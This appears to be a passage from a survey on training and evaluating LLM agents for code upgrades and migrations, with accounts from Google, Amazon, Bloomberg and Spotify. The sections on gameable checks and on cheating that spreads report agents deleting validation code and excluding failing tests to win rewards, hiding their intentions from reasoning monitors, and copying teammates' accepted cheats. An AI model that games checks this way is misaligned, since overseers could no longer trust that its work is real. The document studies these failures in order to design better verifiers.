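Published rewards are often simpler. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two scores, one for compiling and one for the share of tests passed. Where the code can't run, it replaces the test score with the similarity between the model's translation and a reference. Similarity would be a bad reward for upgrades because most of the text stays the same. In *JMigBench*, the untouched functions scored almost as high as the migrated ones.

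A reward also has to distinguish a failed upgrade from a failed check. If Maven Central refuses a download during verification, the upgrade may still be correct. *QwenGyre*, a training system from Alibaba (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), treats a missing verdict as missing rather than as zero, and Mehta and colleagues discard a whole group of attempts if the infrastructure aborts one of them. DepBench counts a missing verdict as a failure, which is acceptable for a benchmark but in training would penalize some correct upgrades at random.

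### What is public about training on upgrades

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a similar training run at LinkedIn. The team trained the open model Qwen3-32B to repair pull requests that did not build. They collected about 1,000 problems, and 81% of the errors concerned dependencies. The agent received the project, an error and a suggested fix, and had tools for upgrading a dependency, editing files and running the build. It received a reward of 1 for a successful build and 0 otherwise.

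The researchers first trained the model on transcripts of successful repairs, then with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with four attempts per task. The trained model solved 27% of the validation problems, up from 7% for the original model, and 24% of the test problems, up from 17%. Of the trained agent's tool calls, 71% ran the build and 14% upgraded a dependency.

These gains came in a simplified version of LinkedIn's repair system, which the researchers built to make training affordable. In the full system, the trained model was only marginally better than the original. This is a good reason to train an agent in the harness that will later run it, especially since GPT-5.5's DepBench score differed by 30 tasks between harnesses.

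*ReCode* (2025) used reinforcement learning on actual version migrations of short pieces of code. The model receives the library's name, the target version, a note on what changed and the old code, and has to write the new code. This is meant to make models follow such notes, which they often ignore. An agent trained this way would still need to learn how to find the note and every place in the code that needs the change.

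Amazon has published tools for training agents on whole projects, but no training results. The reward in its *MigrationBench* example depends on a successful build and preserved tests, and the description doesn't mention a check of the class-file version. If the code has no such check, an agent would get the full reward for doing nothing on a project that already runs on Java 17. The benchmark's criteria include that check, so adding it should be easy.

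Liu and colleagues also released the transcripts of their agents' runs on the 300 selected projects and suggest using them as training data. The four agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,200 runs, of which 672 reached the measured goal, more than the 365 transcripts that LinkedIn used for the first stage of its training. But the leaderboard uses the same 300 projects, so a model trained on the transcripts could score well by remembering the solutions. Some of the 672 may also contain shortcuts that the five criteria miss.

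A May 2026 leaderboard entry from Amazon Science lists Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, with 44.14% minimal migration. The entry gives the approach only as "Agentic" and names no training method. It uses the name of the standard public release, so the model probably wasn't trained further on upgrade tasks, though it may have been. The score doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 300 projects. It would fit 128 out of 290, so some projects may be missing from the result.

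The same model does improve with reinforcement learning on other tasks. Uni-Agent's *RL Training* reports that the model's score rose from 46.2 to 52.0 after GSPO on R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks from real code repositories. Those are ordinary repository tasks, so the result is weak evidence about Java migration.

Model makers disclose even less. In their accounts of coding environments, none of these 2026 reports names upgrades or language migrations as a category:

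| Report | Coding environments | Kinds of task named |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* (2026) | Over 10,000 in 9 languages | Bug fixes, features, refactoring, "others" |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) | Over 100,000 in 12 languages | None |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | No number | Mined repository changes, synthetic features |

The changes collected from GitHub may well include upgrades, since any collection on this scale will pick up some dependency updates. *Beam Model Technical Report* also mentions tasks bought from vendors, whose contents are not public. Wang and colleagues list codebase-wide migration as a type of long task, but they report training results only for other types.

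### The cost of one pass

Suppose a company trains on 1,000 upgrade tasks with 8 attempts each, and verification takes 10 minutes:

```
1,000 tasks x 8 attempts x 10 minutes = 80,000 minutes = 1,333 container-hours
```

DepBench suggests that 10 minutes per check is a reasonable guess, though perhaps a low one. Luo and colleagues set the verifier's time limit at 5 minutes for 102 tasks and at 15 to 70 minutes for the other 101, so the average limit is between 10 and 37 minutes. If every check ran to its limit, each pass would take 1,330 to 5,000 container-hours, but most checks presumably finish earlier.

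A 128-core machine like the one Luo and colleagues used can run 32 containers at once if each gets 4 cores, so 1,333 container-hours take 42 hours. LinkedIn also limited training to 32 builds at a time on each machine, because more would have competed for the processor.

Training takes compute beyond verification, because the agent builds the project repeatedly while it works and its container has to stay open the whole time. With DepBench's limit of 60 minutes per attempt, one pass could take up to 8,000 container-hours, plus time on the graphics processors that run the model. The slowest attempt also delays its whole group, since the algorithm can't calculate any advantage until it has all eight rewards.

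Saving downloads and compiled files shortens every build. LinkedIn cached the projects, the state of their builds and the error messages, and gave each attempt its own folder. A verifier can also do quick checks first, such as reading a version number, which takes seconds. With an all-or-nothing reward, it can skip the tests if the project doesn't compile. Skipping them would have avoided test runs in 44% of DeepSeek-V3's attempts on *FreshBrew*.

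LinkedIn saved more time by training only on the 2,469 cases whose first build took less than 100 seconds. This filter probably removed many large projects with several modules, which are the hardest for agents to migrate.

A trainer can also drop tasks that the model always or never solves. If GPT-5.5's DepBench runs in four harnesses were four attempts in one training group, the model would learn only from the 80 of 203 tasks with mixed results. But even eight attempts are too few to conclude that the model can't solve a task. Among tasks that the model solves one time in ten, the trainer would drop about 43% because all eight attempts failed, and these tasks may be the most useful ones a little later in training.

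Judged by pass rate alone, a task that the model passes four times out of eight looks ideal, even if it passed all four times by excluding the failing tests. Someone should read a few of the successful attempts before the task is used for training.

### What a gameable check teaches

When LinkedIn's researchers extended training from 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the success rate rose to 65%, but the agent had learned to remove validation code, which left fewer checks that could fail the build. The full repair system includes a language model that judges each change and is meant to catch lost test coverage, but the researchers had turned that model off for training and relied on spot checks.

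Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts and excludes the failing tests in another 5%, and the exclusion always passes. A third of the rewarded attempts then use the shortcut. If the model can't solve a task at all, every rewarded attempt uses the shortcut, and at the same 5% rate, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including at least one. Without the loophole, the model would learn nothing from such a group, but now it learns only to cheat. Updates like those in BUMP, where nobody knows whether a repair exists, are therefore risky training tasks unless the verifier is very strict.

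A trainer could add *FreshBrew*'s coverage rule and set the reward to zero for any migration that lowers test coverage by more than 5 percentage points. But May and colleagues chose that limit by auditing models that had not been trained against the rule. Over thousands of training updates, a model might learn to skip tests that account for 4 points of coverage, which the rule would allow.

Adding a judge can lead agents to hide their cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of the reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. It seems safer to keep at least one monitor out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop the training and repair the tasks.

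Reward hacking learned on upgrade tasks may also spread to other work. Vaid cites several studies that found reward hacking spreading from some tasks to unrelated ones, including a November 2025 study of production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. If this holds for upgrades, a model that earned rewards by excluding tests from a Maven build might also cheat when it fixes bugs. LinkedIn's experiment does not settle whether this happens, so training on upgrade tasks should include tests for cheating on other kinds of work.

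### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own study, from November 2026, involved no training. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on released models. Most of the agents got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code fails. They could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

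Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, most of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other agents worked in teams and could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

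In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

An old test that expects behaviour the new version has deliberately changed puts an upgrade agent in the same position as Vaid's faulty test, as happened with ArcadeDB's overflow test. The wording of the task also matters. Without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions lacked that sentence. *FreshBrew*'s prompt similarly tells the agent that the researchers will judge it by a clean Maven run. A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so it may help to tell upgrade agents that some old tests could be out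 of date.

The 94% figure would probably be lower for most upgrades, because they can usually be solved without cheating. In Vaid's experiments, correct programs could never pass, which made a working cheat unusually attractive. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

A company that upgrades hundreds of projects might let its agents read earlier upgrades as examples. If one accepted change skips a test, agents could copy it in the other projects. Starting each project with a fresh agent should help. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat, the cheating rate on a new problem was 70% if the same conversation continued, but 39% if a new agent took over with only written notes. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

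## Upgrades done with language models at Google, Amazon and other companies

Google, Amazon, Bloomberg and Spotify have all published accounts of migrating their own code with language models. These cover work that benchmarks leave out, such as finding the code to change, getting other teams to accept the result and releasing it to users. Most of the reported savings are estimates, and only some of the projects were version upgrades:

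| Company | What the model helped to change | Version upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | Yes, of a library |
| Google | 32-bit identification numbers to 64-bit | No |
| Google | The date library Joda-Time to Java's own date classes | No, a replacement |
| Google | Leftover code from finished experiments | No |
| Amazon | Applications from Java 8 or 11 to Java 17 | Yes, of the language |
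| Bloomberg | C++ build files and Python packaging | No |
| Spotify | Java, the data library Scio, configuration files and more | Partly |

### How Google finds the places to edit

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based tools already handled language-version changes in Google's single huge repository at a fraction of the cost of manual work. Google turned to language models for migrations with too many variations to write rules for. That probably explains why none of the four projects the paper describes is a language-version migration.

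In the largest project, Google migrated identification numbers in its advertising systems. Many were 32-bit integers, and the company expected to run out of unused ones. Developers had once spent about two years migrating a single kind of number by hand. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* that three developers then migrated 39 kinds in twelve months with a model's help.

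A developer starts by naming the field that holds the number. Kythe, Google's index of which code refers to which, lists every place that uses the field, then follows references to those places for up to five steps. The list deliberately includes too many places, because a missed one could cause errors later. Simple rules then sort the list. For example, a test that still uses a small number needs migrating, but a line that only defines a method does not. Developers check the places that no rule covers.

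Some necessary edits are hard to spot even in the right file. Ziftci and colleagues give an example much like this one:

```java
boolean isNew = firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);   // 31 must become 63
```

The program stores a property of the toy in the highest bit of its number, which is bit 31 in a 32-bit integer and bit 63 in a 64-bit one. `firstBitIsOne` already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the line that calls it still compiles after the migration to 64-bit integers but reads the wrong bit. Google's system therefore gives the model the whole file with the suspicious lines marked, and the model may edit any part of it.

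### How Google checks and reviews the edits

The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It tries each file three times, and each attempt has to pass six checks, which run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The model returned an answer.
2. The answer changes more than spaces and line breaks.
3. A parser can read the new file, and its structure differs from the old one.
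4. The model, shown both versions, confirms that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

Only the fourth check relies on a model's judgement. If several attempts pass, the system picks one at random. If none passes, a developer makes the change by hand. A developer then checks every change, corrects it if necessary and sends it to the team that owns the code, which decides whether to accept it. The 39 migrations involved 306 reviewers from 149 teams. For the two largest, the teams also released the new code slowly and watched for problems.

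The test check rejected some correct edits. If a test was already failing for another reason, the model's change had to wait until the code's owners fixed the test.

The study covers 595 code changes (Google's equivalent of pull requests) and 93,574 edits across 39 migrations, two of which account for half of the edits. An edit is one character inserted, deleted or replaced, so a code change averages about 157 edited characters. The model produced 69.46% of the edits and 74.45% of the code changes, but the second figure includes 229 code changes that developers then edited. The other 214, or 36% of all code changes, contained only the model's work.

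The developers estimated that the migrations took half as long as earlier manual ones, but nobody measured the hours. Measured hours would be more convincing, because the same developers had given feedback while Google built the system, and Google's goal for such projects was to save at least half the time.

### Google's JUnit migration

The move from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 is the closest of Google's projects to the upgrades in benchmarks. JUnit 3 recognises a test by its class and by a method name that starts with "test", while JUnit 4 uses annotations. An invented test shows the difference:

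```java
// JUnit 3
public class PriceTest extends TestCase {
    public void testRejectsNegative() {
        try {
            new Price(-1);
            fail("should have thrown an exception");
        } catch (IllegalArgumentException e) {
            // expected
        }
    }
}

// JUnit 4
@RunWith(JUnit4.class)
public class PriceTest {
    @Test
    public void testRejectsNegative() {
        assertThrows(IllegalArgumentException.class, () -> new Price(-1));
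    }
}
```

JUnit 4 still contains the JUnit 3 classes, so tests in the old style keep working. Google wanted to replace the old tests anyway, partly because developers copied their style into new ones. Google already had a list of all its JUnit 3 tests, so finding the places to edit was easy. The prompt mostly listed the rules a person would follow, such as adding `@Test` to each test method. The system built and ran the converted tests and returned any failures to the model for repair. It then divided the changes into small sets and sent them to the tests' owners.

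In three months, Google migrated 5,359 files and changed more than 149,000 lines. About 87% of the generated code went into the repository unchanged. Google limited the number of changes each week because reviewers were the bottleneck.

Running the tests would not catch every mistake in this migration. If the model forgets `@Test` on one method, JUnit 4 ignores that method while the others pass, as in the parcels project. Counting the tests that ran would expose this. A reviewer could also notice it, but someone who receives many nearly identical changes may not read each one closely. The 87% measures how much code reviewers accepted, and some of it could still be wrong.

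Google's highest estimated saving, about 89%, comes from the replacement of Joda-Time. Team leads made the estimate by comparing some of the generated changes with their experience of manual work. It covers only small groups of interdependent files, and the project was still under way. Larger groups were harder because changing a date type in one interface can affect hundreds of files.

### Amazon's move to Java 17

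Amazon's figures come from a very large, real language-version migration. The company used its own coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, which plans the upgrade, changes the code and runs the tests. According to AWS's *How Amazon Q Developer transforms code for Java language upgrades* (2026), the developer reviews a summary and a list of the changes before accepting them. The tool makes only the changes that the new Java version requires, and upgrading the libraries takes an additional run. The first run therefore resembles a minimal migration in Amazon's *MigrationBench*.

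Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, published figures on the company's Java upgrades in August 2024, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Jassy wrote that the average time to upgrade an application to Java 17 had fallen from "typically 50 developer-days to just a few hours". He estimated that this had saved 4,500 developer-years. More than half of Amazon's production Java systems had moved to newer versions in under six months, and developers had shipped 79% of the generated code reviews (proposed changes) without editing them.

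The 4,500 years depend on how long the same upgrades would have taken by hand. Amazon's later customer figures show how many hours it counts as a developer-year, since AWS equates 3,500,000 hours with 1,674 years. With that conversion, the August figures imply:

```
3,500,000 hours / 1,674 years   = about 2,090 hours, or 261 days of 8 hours
4,500 years x 261 days          = about 1,170,000 developer-days
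1,170,000 developer-days / 50   = about 23,500 applications
```

This fits AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, which speaks of "tens of thousands" of applications. The commonly quoted number is 30,000, which would make the saving 39 days per application. The total changes a great deal with other assumptions that Amazon itself has published. In a press release from April 2024, Amazon reported that five people had upgraded more than 1,000 applications in two days, and that many of these would previously have taken "a couple of days" each. The same release quotes a customer, Novacomp, who put the manual upgrade of a project with over 10,000 lines at more than two weeks. Applied to 23,500 applications, the three assumptions give:

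| Manual work per application | Developer-years saved |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 180 |
| 10 days | 900 |
| 50 days | 4,500 |

Two days is probably too low as an average, since the first 1,000 applications may have been easier than the rest. Fifty may be too high. AWS describes a different method of estimating, which multiplies the number of migrated dependencies by the time each one takes, "a day or more". That seems high for an average dependency, since most new releases break nothing in the programs that use them. Amazon's applications could be harder to upgrade than those public projects, but without timed manual upgrades there is no way to check.

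Comparing the tool only with manual work also favours it, since rule-based tools such as OpenRewrite can finish some upgrades on their own. Some of the applications might have stayed on Java 8 for years if upgrading them had still taken a lot of work. Upgrading such applications is valuable but doesn't free up developers' time.

Amazon also reports savings of $260 million a year, which AWS estimated from the servers it could remove because applications ran faster on Java 17. Upgrading by any other method would have saved as much, but the tool brought the savings sooner.

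The 79% excludes applications for which the tool produced no code review. These would count as failures on a benchmark. The figure also depends on the quality of the changes and how strictly developers reviewed them. The closest figure from Google's identification-number project is lower, though the work was different. Of the 443 code changes that the model started, 214 (48%) needed no further edits by a developer.

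Since then, Amazon has mostly reported on customers of AWS Transform, a migration service it launched in May 2025:

- AWS first counted 1,009,000 hours of manual work saved, or 483 developer-years.
- In 2026, AWS gave 810 developer-years across thousands of customers.
- The later total is the 1,674 developer-years used in the calculation above.

These totals also include work on Windows programs and mainframes, so they are not updates of the Java figures. Even the last total is little more than a third of Amazon's 2024 estimate for its own applications, which suggests that the two estimates count very different things. In a customer example closer to the migrations in *Poly-MigrationBench*, AWS reports that Air Canada upgraded its Node.js versions within days, with a "90% efficacy rate", but doesn't define the term.

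### Bloomberg's pipelines of rules and models

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to every pull request, including those that nobody accepted, in two migrations at Bloomberg, the financial data company. One moved C++ projects from an internal build tool to CMake, a standard one, and the other moved Python programs to a new packaging system. Neither is a version upgrade, but both change how a project declares its dependencies.

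Rules sort the repositories, collect information about them and check the results. The model does only the part that varies between repositories. For C++, it doesn't even write the new build file. It extracts the facts from the old one, and a template turns them into CMake code. For an invented project, the two steps could look like this:

```
The model extracts:
{ "name": "pricing", "sources": ["price.cpp", "quote.cpp"], "libraries": ["mathlib"] }

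The template writes:
add_library(pricing price.cpp quote.cpp)
target_link_libraries(pricing PRIVATE mathlib)
```

A bug in the template can be fixed once for every repository. The pipeline builds the project and runs its unit tests before it opens a pull request. If a check fails, the model gets the errors and can try again, up to three times.

The Python programs varied too much for templates, so the model edits the files itself. The checks are also weaker. The pipeline applies seven rules that check for known mistakes and compares the program's `--help` output before and after, but it doesn't run the project's own tests. A wrong dependency can pass these checks and cause a failure only after deployment. Corchero and colleagues reduced this risk by using production data on which modules each program loads. Source code alone can be misleading because, for example, a program that imports `PIL`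 needs the pillow package.

A central team looked through the pull requests in batches and passed them to the teams that own the code. At the end of June 2026, at least two months after each pull request had opened, the results were:

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

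Corchero and colleagues conclude that producing the changes is no longer the bottleneck. Owners must review, test and deploy each change, and were more willing to when the pipeline had already built and tested it. The C++ projects also resemble each other more, and a part-time engineer supported their reviews, so the better checks may explain only part of the gap.

Of 51 repositories whose owners had rejected a Python pull request, 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the generated changes. Some owners started over because they could not add their own edits to the pipeline's pull request. One developer complained that a change had broken unit tests. The pipeline could have caught this by running the tests.

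The team estimates that the 729 merged changes would have taken well over a thousand person-days by hand, at one to two days per repository. This estimate also comes from the people who built the system, but it counts only merged changes and assumes far less manual effort than Amazon's.

### Spotify's background agent

Spotify had automated much of its maintenance before it used language models. Its Fleet Management system runs a script across thousands of software components and opens a pull request for each. Spotify also keeps a central list of Java library versions, and one line in a project's pom.xml selects which edition of the list to use. Whenever somebody proposes a change to the list, tests check that its libraries work together.

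Spotify's scripts became unwieldy for harder changes. The one that updates Maven dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines because of special cases, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). Spotify therefore built an agent, called Honk, that works from an engineer's written description of the migration instead of a script. Fleet Management chooses the repositories, and Honk edits each one. The system runs formatting checks, builds and tests, and another language model can judge the changes before the pull request opens.

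By November 2025, Spotify had merged more than 1,500 pull requests from its agent, Honk. Some were upgrades with breaking changes, such as moving data pipelines to the newest version of Scio. Spotify reports a time saving of 60–90% compared with writing the code by hand, but doesn't explain how it measured this or whether the figure includes the time owners spent on review. Anthropic, whose models Honk runs on, gives only the top of that range in the title *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*.

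Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) gives a much larger number, 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of which the system merged without a person. That total covers several years of Fleet Management and includes pull requests made by simple scripts before the agent was introduced. Spotify also mentions a Java migration across its backend services that took three calendar days. That figure can't be compared with Amazon's developer-days, and Spotify doesn't give the Java versions or the number of services.

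### An upgrade that passed and then failed

Earlier in 2026, a dependency upgrade at Spotify passed the company's checks and then failed for users. Singer, who heads technology and platforms there, mentioned the failure that September in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, but didn't name the library, describe the fault or attribute the upgrade to the AI agent. It may have come from an ordinary script.

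In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the code. The last two limit the damage from faults that get past the checks. If an upgrade goes out at night, the people who understand the program may not see the errors until morning.

Singer mentions only this failure and gives no failure rate. Even a very reliable process will eventually let a bad change through if it handles millions of automated changes, so one incident is weak evidence about how safe such upgrades are.

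### Company checks and benchmark checks

In most of these company workflows, a person reviews changes that pass the automatic checks, whereas on a benchmark a program decides once whether an upgrade succeeded. Review can catch some of the shortcuts described earlier, such as the two tests that the DaisyDiff agent excluded in pom.xml. Reviewers can also settle questions that tests leave open. The owners of ArcadeDB, for example, could have told an agent that they wanted the new exception. At Google, reviewers also add tests for changed lines that have none, a problem that *FreshBrew*'s coverage rule measures but does not fix.

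These advantages depend on someone reading the change carefully. At Google and Bloomberg, reviewers could not keep up with the changes, and Spotify merges most automated pull requests without review. Merging without review may be sensible for a small library update that passes good tests.

Releasing an upgrade gradually and monitoring it can reveal faults that no test covers, such as a date format that another company's program misreads. A benchmark has no users to run into such faults. However, the faults may affect real users before the team reverses the change.

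Companies can also skip tasks, whereas a benchmark counts a missing result as a failure. Bloomberg's pipeline opened pull requests for 212 of 337 tasks in the three groups of Python repositories that had their own prompts. It deliberately skipped most of the others, for example because it could not identify a dependency. This is sensible for a company, but it means that merge rates exclude many difficult tasks.

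Benchmarks are better than company figures for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks and the same checks. Company figures also depend on the choice of projects, the tools around the model and the patience of reviewers. Bloomberg, for example, changed both its main model and its prompts during the project, so even its own team can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Missing comparisons and commercial interests

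None of the four companies reports a controlled comparison of the same migrations with and without a language model. A company with thousands of similar applications could run one by randomly assigning 200 to either the agent or its usual process, then recording all the hours spent, including review and repairs after release. Corchero and colleagues considered a smaller experiment, with and without production data, but decided against it because of the cost and because the repositories belonged to live products.

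*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison at Google, with 29,000 developers, of ordinary Gemini and a version trained on Google's internal code. The trained version needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation, and about 17% more of its code survived. Google also uses this version for large migrations. The experiment shows that a controlled test with working developers is possible, but it compared the two models in general coding work, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves in a migration.

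Most of the companies also sell related products. Amazon sells the tools behind its figures, Spotify offers Honk and its fleet software to other companies, and Google sells access to Gemini. A company has little reason to publish a migration that went badly or to choose a cautious estimate of manual work, though this doesn't make the published figures false.

Bloomberg's pipelines are internal tools, and its account contains the least favorable numbers of the four. Its merge rates are probably the most useful guide for a company planning a migration without a deadline. Owners would probably accept more changes in a migration off a Java version that will soon lose its security fixes, because that work is more urgent.
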